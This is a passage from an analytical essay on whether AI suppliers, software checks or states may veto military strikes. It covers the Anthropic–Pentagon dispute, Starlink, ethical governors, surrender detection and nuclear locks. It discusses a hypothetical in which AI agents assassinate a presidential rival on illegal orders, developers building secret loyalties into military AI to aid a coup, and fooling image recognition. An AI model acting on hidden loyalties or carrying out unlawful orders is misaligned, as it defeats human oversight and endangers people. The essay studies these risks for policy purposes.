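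A usage policy goes further, because it forbids the use. It is closer to a car rental agreement that bars customers from driving off-road. Such terms are common, and nobody thinks a rental company is passing laws when it sets them. A customer who breaks them may have to pay for the damage, but the agreement does not physically prevent the customer from driving off-road. Anthropic's contractual limits on the Pentagon were of this kind.

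A trained refusal is more like a cut-out that stops the crane from lifting more than ten tonnes. The maker can adjust it for a particular buyer. According to the brief, Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might decline to work with. But the buyer has to know what the model will refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, worried about red lines embedded in the software "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic answered that the government could test any aspect of a model's behaviour before using it. That is a fair answer, but testing covers only the uses that testers think of.

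In another respect, the comparison with a warning understates the supplier's case. Commanders can accept a risk to their own troops as part of their job, but civilians near a target have not accepted any risk, and a warning to the Pentagon does not protect them. Amodei said that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops or civilians at risk. A seller who expects a customer to injure other people with a product has a reason to withhold it, even if the customer has read the warning and accepts the risk. But this is again a reason to refuse the sale, and it rests on conscience as well as engineering.

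### When the government cannot simply buy elsewhere

The supplier's argument depends on the buyer being free to leave. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard Anthropic's case, thought the Pentagon was free to do so. In her March 2026 ruling, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), she wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The order Lin (2026) issued that day left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that it could also end contracts for its own convenience, decline to award new ones or negotiate the removal of a subcontractor. Hegseth had said there were other vendors.

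Michael remembered the position differently. According to Fortune (2026), he said on a podcast that he was shocked to learn how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic. After the raid that captured Maduro, he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American forces at risk. He then took the problem to Hegseth.

Both accounts can be true, because changing suppliers takes time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work, and a rival starting from nothing might need about as long. The Pentagon could therefore replace any supplier it disliked over a year or two. But if a model unexpectedly refused during the ten minutes available for a strike on the car-bomb workshop, an officer could switch to another only if it was already cleared and running alongside.

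A war makes leaving harder still, since staff have to replace a tool while they are relying on it. Amodei partly addressed this problem by promising to keep the models available for as long as a transition required, so the Pentagon did not face a sudden cut-off. But his offer was on Anthropic's proposed terms, so the Pentagon would have had to accept both of the limits it had rejected during the transition.

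The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic is weaker because the Pentagon let itself become so dependent, although the troops who would suffer from a refusal had no part in the purchasing decisions. A second supplier would not help if every capable company adopted the same limit. Companies could do that without coordinating, because their engineers share the same worries, and the government would then have no one to buy from.

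The supplier also has to be free to leave. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes emails between Amodei and Michael that show their negotiation had reached an impasse. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", while Amodei objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic, so he was not a disinterested judge. On the supplier's view, the two sides should then have parted. Hegseth instead threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, and later labelled the company a security risk. A company is not free to set terms if the government can force it to supply its product or blacklist it for refusing, so the Pentagon itself undermined the bargain.

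Four technology trade associations made this point in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding of supply chain risk, without following the steps that Congress requires. They wrote that if an agency can do that, technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They also argued that forcing a company to alter an "expressive product" raises a free-speech problem. Many of the associations' members sell to the government, and many use Claude in what they sell, so they had money at stake. Their prediction still matters, because if suppliers leave the market for fear of punishment, the Pentagon will depend more heavily on those that remain. The brief defends a company's right to bargain without reprisal,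 but it does not settle whether a refusal inside a working military system is legitimate.

### Starlink and Crimea

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units came to depend on it for communications and for steering drones, and no other service could match it. That September, Ukraine used Starlink to guide sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore without exploding.

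Most people first heard of this a year later, from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Readers took this to mean that Musk had cut the connection to stop an attack in progress. Musk replied that SpaceX had turned nothing off, because Starlink was not active in that area. He said that Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, and that he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

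Isaacson then corrected his story. He had mistakenly thought that Musk made the decision on the night of the attack. Musk now told him that the restriction was already in place, that the Ukrainians had not known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it that night. The Washington Post also corrected the extract it had published from the book. The revised account contains two decisions, an earlier one to exclude the Crimean coast and a refusal during the operation to change it. This account rests heavily on Musk's word.

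Starlink's satellites could have carried the signal, so neither decision was about what the product was fit to do. Musk feared that a successful attack would escalate the war, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons. Ukraine later struck the fleet at Sevastopol several times without a nuclear response, though that does not prove he was wrong about September 2022. Feaver's principle leaves it to elected leaders to judge whether an attack is worth the risk of escalation, and Ukraine's leaders had made that judgement. Musk also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing the service there without Washington's approval, and that he would have switched it on if the President had told him to. If sanctions were the real obstacle, Musk was obeying a limit set by an accountable government rather than claiming a right of his own to refuse.

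A separate incident came closer to the story Isaacson withdrew. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to its sources, troops lost communications and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. The sources were anonymous, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the sources were right, a supplier withdrew a service that soldiers were already using in battle, which is hard to defend under any theory about terms of sale.

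A supplier that refuses in advance gives the customer time to plan around the refusal, provided the customer knows about it. If Ukrainian planners had known where coverage ended, they could have guided the drones by other means or kept them in port. Because they did not know, the restriction had much the same effect as cutting the connection during the attack would have had, even though it was set beforehand.

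SpaceX could change its network's coverage while the drones were at sea, so the Ukrainians could ask it to, and Musk's answer decided the outcome of their attack. Anthropic could not alter a model it had delivered. But if the Pentagon had to telephone the company for exceptions, as Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed, whoever took the call would have been deciding about a particular operation, as Musk did. A supplier that wants to stay out of operations therefore has to give up the power to grant exceptions, even though a limit without exceptions will look absurd to a commander facing incoming missiles. The contract could instead let a named Pentagon official suspend the limit and record the reasons, but then the limit would hold only as long as that official wanted it to.

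## The view that a check is justified by the wrongs it prevents

The right to be wrong that Feaver describes ends where an order becomes illegal. Military law requires unelected soldiers to refuse an illegal order to kill. A private must refuse to shoot prisoners even if a general orders it. The refusal seems right because of the law and the lives at stake, and no vote has to approve it. On this view, a program that prevented the same killing would not need a vote either.

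### The duty to refuse

Under American rules for courts-martial, soldiers accused of a crime can plead in their defence that a superior ordered it, but the plea fails if they knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, has a similar rule. It accepts the plea only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

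Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. A lieutenant who merely doubts whether a strike is proportionate will therefore usually have to obey.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders has some democratic backing in the United States, because Congress enacted American military law, but it does not depend on that backing. The judges at Nuremberg held German officials and officers responsible for crimes that their own government had ordered, and no government today could lawfully abolish the duty by referendum.

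The duty to refuse needs someone to hold it, and armed forces could replace many of those people with software. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) discusses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a President orders SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the President were immune from prosecution, the team would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prison would give its members a strong motive to do so. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system. If its developers have trained it only to be loyal, it might carry out an order that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan hope no human soldier would.

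Some critics think software could never replace what the soldier contributes. Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, argue that a machine can run any number of checks but cannot pause for moral reflection. They may be right, but a check can still save prisoners' lives without moral reflection. The bigger loss comes where the law gives no protection. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, such as a man they catch washing in a river. A check that contained only the legal rules would let the weapon fire at him. Most writing on autonomous weapons concerns breaches of specific rules of war, as *Programmed to Obey* (2025) observes, but Shany and Shereshevsky discuss the choice to hold back in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*.

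### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for extending the duty to machines. It proposes that AI agents, systems that can do a skilled person's work at a computer, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when getting caught would hurt their masters more than the crime would help them.

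They imagine an election in 2032 in which President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens. Palmer secretly uses an AI adviser that can transmit military orders to tell a group of AI agents for cyber operations to kill Stephens. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, leaving traces that point to foreign hackers. No human below the President has the chance to refuse the order.

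The larger fear is of a coup. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. A leader could staff the armed forces with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build secret loyalties into the systems, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers adopt rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, and back them with technical safeguards and audits for hidden loyalties.

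An election does little to justify obedience in these cases. The President in the story won office fairly, but she is using it to prevent voters from removing her. People who believe that only removable officials may stop a use of force have little ground to object to a check that keeps officials removable.

But the software may fail to recognize a coup. Two rival governments might each claim to be the lawful one and order the army to arrest the other. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* that military AI could either obey its best interpretation of the law in such a crisis or stay out of it and leave the matter to human forces. Staying out would favor the side with more tanks if the other side depends on the AI. A developer who secretly sided with the plotters could also train the army's systems to refuse to defend the parliament, so the audits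 matter as much as the rules.

### Why the law, and whose reading of it

A company could also train its models to follow its own ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has a better claim to guide the models, because in a republic elected legislators make it and independent courts interpret it. People also agree much more about where to find the law than about where to find morality, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the controversy in early 2024 when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many people saw this as a sign that the company's politics had influenced its product.

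This argument would not support the limits that Anthropic defended in 2026. A law-following model would have carried out the legal mass surveillance that Amodei objected to. Law-following AI is compatible with an any-lawful-use clause, since the clause gives the government no right to unlawful help, so the Pentagon could accept the proposal in full and still reject both of Anthropic's limits.

The two sides would then disagree about who decides what is lawful. If the model adopts the executive's reading of the law, it will not stop a President whose lawyers have approved the strike. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss letting an AI agent predict what a court would decide. That could work for tax audits or search warrants, because judges rule on them constantly. But strikes seldom reach a court, so a model would have few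 decisions to base its predictions on. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that such a requirement would not intrude on the President's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, but they list the question as open.

They are most confident about the government's coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. A strike abroad is harder to judge because its lawfulness often depends on secret intelligence and an assessment of proportionality. The soldier's duty suggests limiting software to refusing only what any ordinary person would recognize as a crime, so that it would rarely have to choose between competing interpretations of the law. A model that refused every order it rated more likely illegal than legal would exercise a wider power to refuse than any soldier has.

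### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers worked on such vetoes for lethal robots long before language models. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first program that reasoned explicitly about ethics. The program was an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army's research office supported the work, and the group built a prototype in a robot simulator.

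The governor sits between the software that proposes a shot and the hardware that fires it. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is near a hospital. Each identification of a target carries a confidence score, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If even one prohibition applies, it suppresses the shot.
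3. It looks for an obligation to fire in the current rules of engagement. If it finds none, it also holds fire.
4. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that would do the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation does, and some combination of weapon and position keeps the harm within limits. When the governor suppresses a shot, it shows the operator which constraint prevented it. Operators can switch off individual constraints, but changing those that encode the law of war requires special permission from two people.

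The governor can veto an attack or change its weapon and angle, and the third step treats some killings as required. The governor would create an authorization gap only if a supplier, rather than the military, chose the constraints.

### A weapon that only holds back

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) consider Arkin's design too ambitious. To judge everything that is permissible in war, software has to interpret a huge range of facts and settle conflicts between rules, and they think this complexity could itself introduce fatal errors. They propose "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, which recognizes only a short list of things a weapon must not hit.

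People choose the target in the normal way and send it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its seeker checks for a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site, or a sign of surrender. If the seeker detects one that the people who chose the target did not expect, the weapon aborts the attack and keeps a record for later review. Otherwise it continues. The weapon never selects a target or decides that someone should die.

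In the workshop example, an ambulance with a red crescent on its roof might pull up after the missile has left the drone, giving the drone crew perhaps three seconds to notice. A seeker that recognized the emblem could steer the missile into open ground, and the commander who ordered the strike would probably be grateful. MinAI resembles the soldier's duty more closely than the governor does, because it responds to what nearly anybody would recognize as a reason to stop, and usually to facts the commander did not have.

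The design would not prevent all the tragedies that Galliott and Scholz use to argue for it. In one of their examples, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. A train carries no protective emblem, so the seeker would have to recognize the civilians themselves. If the list included "probably civilians", the software would have to make the uncertain judgements that Galliott and Scholz wanted to avoid.

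### Recognizing surrender

Surrender is the hardest item on that short list because it is a behavior that takes many forms. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) proposes that military AI should be able to recognize it. He distinguishes a policy safeguard, which a company adds for its own reasons and can drop when its strategy changes, from a "lawful operational safeguard", which helps a military meet duties it already has. The Geneva Conventions protect fighters who have laid down their arms. Customary law also forbids attacks on people who clearly surrender, and it binds even states that have not joined the later treaties.

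Nardacci's main argument is that if a weapon system is faster than its operator, a safeguard inside it may be the only thing that can respond to raised hands in time. People take roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds to react to a signal they are expecting. Telling a fighter from someone surrendering takes longer, perhaps seconds under stress. Some weapons detect, evaluate and fire within a few seconds.

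He gives the example of a surveillance drone over a city that sorts people into threats and non-threats. A fighter drops his weapon and raises his hands, but the software has no category for that and keeps reporting him as present in the threat zone. The operator trusts the display and authorizes the attack. A "possible surrender" flag would have given the operator the crucial fact and left the decision with them. A flag restricts the operator far less than a veto does, so it is easier to justify.

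Nardacci founded the association that promotes the idea, and his paper reports no tests of a working system. He claims only that leaving out a feasible safeguard deserves legal scrutiny, because commanders can be responsible for crimes they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. He cites Article 28 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions for this, but that article concerns medical aircraft; Articles 86 and 87 cover commanders. He also excludes general-purpose language models, so his argument supports putting a surrender detector in a drone but does not justify a supplier's chatbot refusing to discuss targets.

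### How much of the law fits into code

Each of these designs assumes that software can apply the law of war. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues report the view that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract, and that states often consider it largely impossible to define the conduct that makes a civilian a lawful target. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. Arkin's fourth step minimizes damage, but someone still has to decide how much damage is acceptable for a given target.

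Even a rule that looks simple can change when it is turned into code. One of the prototype's sample prohibitions blocks any shot at an identified target close to a cultural landmark. The law protects the landmark itself, with exceptions if the enemy uses it to fight, and requires attackers to limit damage nearby, but it does not ban every shot in the area. Under the coded rule, the bomb-makers could protect themselves from attack by moving their workshop next to a mosque.

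Language models have weakened part of this objection, because they can read the legal text itself. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a B was the highest grade that GPT-3.5 got in law school exams in 2022, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was getting several A+ grades. Models have improved since. But an exam supplies the facts, while a weapon has to establish them from imperfect sensor data. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that Arkin's governor classifies a situation correctly in the first place. A model could know the law on surrender perfectly and still mistake a raised rifle for a raised arm. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of intent, on which many laws depend.

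Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, prove that no program can always make one kind of moral choice correctly. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the code could ever send a train into a group of workers, and release her if it could not. All the facts are available and exactly one choice is right, but no program can make that choice correctly for every piece of code she might deliver.

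The proof relies on a result of Alan Turing's. Suppose a program *A* could always determine whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. Then a programmer could write a second program, *B*, that takes a program's text and uses *A* to determine whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. If *A* outputs yes, *B* runs forever, and if *A* outputs no, *B* stops. When *B* runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what *A* outputs, so *A* is wrong about *B* and cannot exist. Deciding whether a piece of code will ever send the train the wrong way is at least as hard as deciding whether a program stops.

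The proof is sound, but it does not rule out a useful veto. The robot has to judge every possible program, while a weapon's check has to judge one scene in limited time. A checker can also avoid one type of mistake completely if it accepts more of the other. If the robot released the engineer only when it could prove her code safe, it would never free a saboteur, but it would detain some innocent people. A veto can likewise withhold fire whenever it is unsure, which would be a good policy if withholding fire were harmless.

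### Whether a veto can only save lives

The check in Galliott and Scholz's design seems harmless. It can only withhold fire, so it cannot kill anyone by firing a weapon by mistake. At worst, apparently, a lawful strike fails and the commander tries again. If that were always so, a supplier would need much less authority to build in a veto than to build in a trigger.

Some strikes can wait, such as one on a bridge that will still be there tomorrow. But in the workshop example, nine soldiers at a checkpoint die because of a false block. If a ship's defensive gun misidentifies an incoming missile as an airliner and doesn't fire, the whole crew may die. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn about a weapon that wrongly blocks an attack on a lawful target while allied troops depend on it.

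A defender of the asymmetry can answer that the enemy, not the software, kills those soldiers, and that killing is worse than failing to save. This distinction has some force, but it would have more if the soldiers had never had the weapon. They went to the checkpoint relying on it, so a hidden veto is more like taking away their protection than declining to provide it.

A narrower reply is to exempt self-defence, so that the veto applies only to planned attacks. That fits the rules of engagement, but a commander can evade the check by describing an attack as defence. A record of each such claim would at least give investigators something to examine.

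Enemies can also exploit a veto. If a red cross on a roof stops a missile, fighters will be tempted to paint false ones. Attacking an enemy after feigning protected status is perfidy under the law, and misusing the emblem is unlawful even without an attack. Galliott and Scholz answer that wide-area surveillance might spot false emblems, and that the military could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Because the weapon reacts only to unexpected signs, planners who have already exposed a fake can set it to ignore that one. This works for a fixed building but helps less when a truck raises a white flag thirty seconds before impact.

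Attackers can also target the image recognition itself. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs to look worn, and software read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour limit. A second team found that a different kind of system, which first locates the sign in the whole scene, recognized the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a universal trick is unlikely to work across real angles, distances and light, though they want more research. The experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and involved road signs rather than weapons. A risk of scale remains, because one trick can cause the same mistake in a thousand missiles running identical software, whereas a soldier who falls for a trick makes only one mistake.

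Nardacci replies that soldiers have always faced false surrenders, and the law has never let armies ignore white flags because of them. That answers the claim that recognizing surrenders is pointless. It does not show that a machine should have the last word, and his preferred response to an ambiguous signal is often to pause and ask a person.

A veto can also lead to civilian deaths without blocking anything. If a missile's seeker fails to recognize the red cross on a hospital, the missile hits the hospital, just as it would have without the check. But commanders who trust the seeker may study targets less carefully beforehand, so more missiles could be aimed at hospitals. Whether this happens, and how often real checks allow strikes they should block or block strikes they should allow, are empirical questions.

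### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that fits this view well. He argued that a directive should reflect the reasons people already have for acting. The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on those reasons by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. Their directive then replaces your own weighing of the matter. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if they then reopen every point.

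The test does not require a government to be elected, though election may help explain why its directives are good. Authority can also vary from person to person. In one of Raz's examples, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even though most people are.

A commander already has reasons to win, protect the troops, obey the law and spare civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 strikes a commander would approve are wrongful, and that a check stops 3 of those 5 but also blocks 4 of the 95 good ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the commander does worse by these reasons with the check, making 6 errors instead of 5. If a wrongful strike is twice as bad as a false block, the commander does better, because the weighted total falls from 10 to 8. The break-even point comes when a wrongful strike is a third worse than a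 false block. Whether a check passes Raz's test therefore depends on how the errors are weighted as well as on its accuracy, and Santoro would leave the weighting to doctrine and political leaders.

A narrow check is the most likely to meet Raz's standard. Almost nothing a commander wants from a strike on the workshop outweighs the harm of hitting an ambulance that nobody knew was there, and the missile's seeker is closer to the scene than the commander is. A language model that judges proportionality from a written summary has a much weaker claim to authority, because the staff usually know more than the summary contains. The same software might have authority over a tired lieutenant with one video feed but not over a headquarters with ten.

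Even where a check passes, Raz's account supports an override. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. If you add thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, you can see that the total is clearly wrong without redoing the sum. A person can reject a directive for a clear mistake and still defer to the authority on everything else. Soldiers do much the same when they obey all orders except manifestly unlawful ones. A commander could similarly accept a check's verdict unless it was clearly wrong, for instance because the "hospital" it had identified was a known decoy.

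Raz later added a condition that partly supports the democratic argument. An authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, which is why a wise stranger has no authority over whom you marry. Feaver makes a similar claim for voters and their officials when he says they have a right to be wrong. His claim is persuasive about whether to fight a war or how much risk to accept in it, but not about bombing a hospital by mistake, since no public has an interest in being free to make that mistake.

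A harder problem is that Raz was explaining why a person should follow a directive, whereas a missile that turns away removes the commander's choice. Even if the commander would have done well to obey a warning, that alone does not entitle a supplier to force the result, just as giving good advice does not entitle a doctor to lock a patient's fridge. But a patient can ask for the lock. Similarly, a commander who knows that the check has better information in the last three seconds has good reason to want it in the missile, and so does a government that must answer for what its missiles hit. If they asked for it, the check would have their authority behind it as well as its results.

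## The view that the state must order the check

Governments have been asking for locks on their own weapons since the early 1960s. Their example supports the middle position that a machine may block a strike if an authorized public body has decided that it should.

People who hold this position can accept Hegseth's premise that only removable officials may make binding decisions about lethal force. They add that officials can make such decisions in advance. A President who orders a lock for every warhead has made such a decision, and so has a legislature that requires a surrender detector in every missile. When the weapon later withholds fire, it carries out that decision. Officials have chosen how many false blocks to accept in return for fewer wrongful strikes. Troops can train with the check, and voters know whom to blame if it fails. A supplier's hidden refusal might stop the same strikes,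 but no official whom voters can remove would have chosen it.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In July 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the armed forces to take custody of America's atomic bombs. The bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could detonate it. President Truman refused and kept them in civilian hands. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

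By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and custody alone no longer gave much protection. According to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*, President Kennedy and his national security adviser halted the transfers until they had plans for locks. Officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that concern about the allies first motivated the locks, and he lists rogue or pressured American troops among the other dangers.

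These were the permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming without a code. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things such a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Keep American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
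4. Make a stolen weapon useless.

He thought the available equipment would probably stop deranged individuals and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Making stolen weapons useless would take more work on devices that destroy a weapon if anyone tries to bypass its lock.

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the widest of the five programmes Wiesner had offered, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. On bombs that engineers could not easily refit, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Kennedy noted that the programme needed extra money, so Congress also had a say.

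Many officers disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough. Commanders feared that a jammed lock or a missing code would leave them with a weapon they couldn't use during a war. Bellovin records that the device was originally called a "Prohibited Action Link", and officials settled on a word that sounded less like a ban. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision about long-range missiles until they had studied a feasibility report. Submarines were the last to get the locks, and Knight-Boyle writes that until 1997 their crews could still technically launch if they lost contact with higher command.

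The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Claude in 2026, that it might fail at the worst moment. Wiesner had answered the earlier complaint by saying that the equipment was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that the government could release the code to American custodians in the field if circumstances demanded it, restoring the previous state of readiness. Where to keep the code was a separate decision. In a memo held by the National Security Archive, General Maxwell Taylor wrote that planners needed to know, among other things, where in the chain of command the code would be held.

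A lock that can stop an officer from firing without orders adds to the President's control because it removes a power the officer never had the right to use. A President's exclusive right to decide means little if a colonel can fire anyway. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), when the President orders a strike, the Pentagon's war room sends unlock codes to the crews as part of the launch order, in a system designed "to speedily enable, not block" the strike.

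For the same reason, the locks are a limited precedent. They would not stop a President, who needs nobody's approval to order a nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with that arrangement. A lock also checks only whether the crew has the code, so it would let a crew with the code fire at any target. A government that orders software to recognize hospitals delegates some judgement to it, which Kennedy did not have to do with the locks.

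State authority did not guarantee good rules. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even though China might have had no part in the attack. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson urged him to revise the orders, and he did. The orders had carried an appalling risk for eleven years despite their democratic authority. The best argument for that authority is that it allowed an elected leader to correct them.

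### No-strike lists

A no-strike list concerns the target, and American combatant commands compile these lists for their regions. The entries include hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. Intelligence agencies, allied governments and aid groups supply many of them. A separate restricted list covers lawful targets that need special care, such as a power station that commanders want to leave repairable.

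If staff find a proposed target on the list, they are under orders not to attack it on their own judgement. A listed building can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it to fight, though a hospital is normally entitled to a warning first. Somebody with the authority then has to lift the entry or approve the attack. If the car-bomb workshop turned out to occupy the ground floor of a listed school, the officer in the strike cell would have to ask a commander with that power.

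Software that checks target coordinates against the no-strike list and blocks any match is an algorithmic veto whose authority is easy to trace. It makes an existing order harder to overlook without giving anyone new power. This matters because a crew may not have the list, as happened in the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The software also depends on the list being current. It cannot protect a new clinic that has not been added, and it will keep protecting a closed school until someone updates the entry.

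Aid groups often know the locations of their clinics better than the military does, but they only propose entries, and a commander decides. A supplier could take a similar role. Anthropic knows more than most officers about how Claude fails, so it could propose blocks and provide evidence for them, and the Pentagon could adopt, narrow or reject each one.

### Launchers that could not fire far

In 2022 the United States sent Ukraine 20 HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers, with rockets that fly about 50 miles. According to a Wall Street Journal report, the Pentagon had first altered the launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles such as the American ATACMS, which can fly up to about 190 miles. The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine* and Trevithick's (2022) *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* both covered the report. The German broadcaster DW added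 that the block would work even if Ukraine bought such missiles on the world market. An unnamed American official said the aim was to reduce the risk of escalation with Russia.

American officials had a fair claim to set this limit. Russia had said that supplying long-range missiles would make the United States a party to the war, and American voters would have borne the consequences. But Ukraine's elected government had its own view of the risk, as in the Starlink case, and nobody in its chain of command had given the Pentagon the power to restrict the launchers. The limit therefore had democratic authority in the United States but not in Ukraine, where the United States was in the same position as any other supplier.

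The limit was also crude. A launcher that cannot fire 190 miles cannot hit an airfield deep inside Russia or an ammunition depot 100 miles behind the front in occupied Ukraine, but only a strike on the airfield would clearly raise the danger the official described.

A government's democratic authority comes from its own public, and supplying a weapon to another country does not extend that authority there. The government can refuse to supply the weapon, or supply it on terms the other government knows about and accepts. NATO's nuclear locks came closer to the second arrangement, because allied governments knew that the Americans were keeping control of the warheads, even if they wanted more of a say. Italy sought "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. Britain had asked for something similar in 1950, when Clement Attlee tried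 to get a written promise of consultation, but Truman would say only that he hoped to keep the prime minister informed.

An ally can press for changes to an open policy, but it can't accept or dispute an alteration kept secret from it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in May 2024 the President allowed Ukraine to use American weapons against forces in Russia that were attacking the Kharkiv region or preparing to, but kept the ban on long-range strikes inside Russia. Ukraine could physically have broken that rule, at the risk of losing supplies, so the rule resembled a usage policy more than a veto.

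### When people accept a block from someone they did not elect

Democracies often let unelected people block elected ones. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the legality of the army's targeted killings of suspected militants depended on the case. It required strong evidence, arrest where feasible and an independent investigation afterwards. In 2017 France's nuclear safety authority made EDF, the mostly state-owned power company, shut down four reactors until it had strengthened a canal bank. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites the boards that review medical research in the United States. Congress and regulators acted after the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left black men's syphilis untreated for decades, and federally funded scientists now need a board's approval before they experiment on people.

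A reactor inspector has authority only because a law grants it. Elected legislators created the post, and they can change or abolish it.

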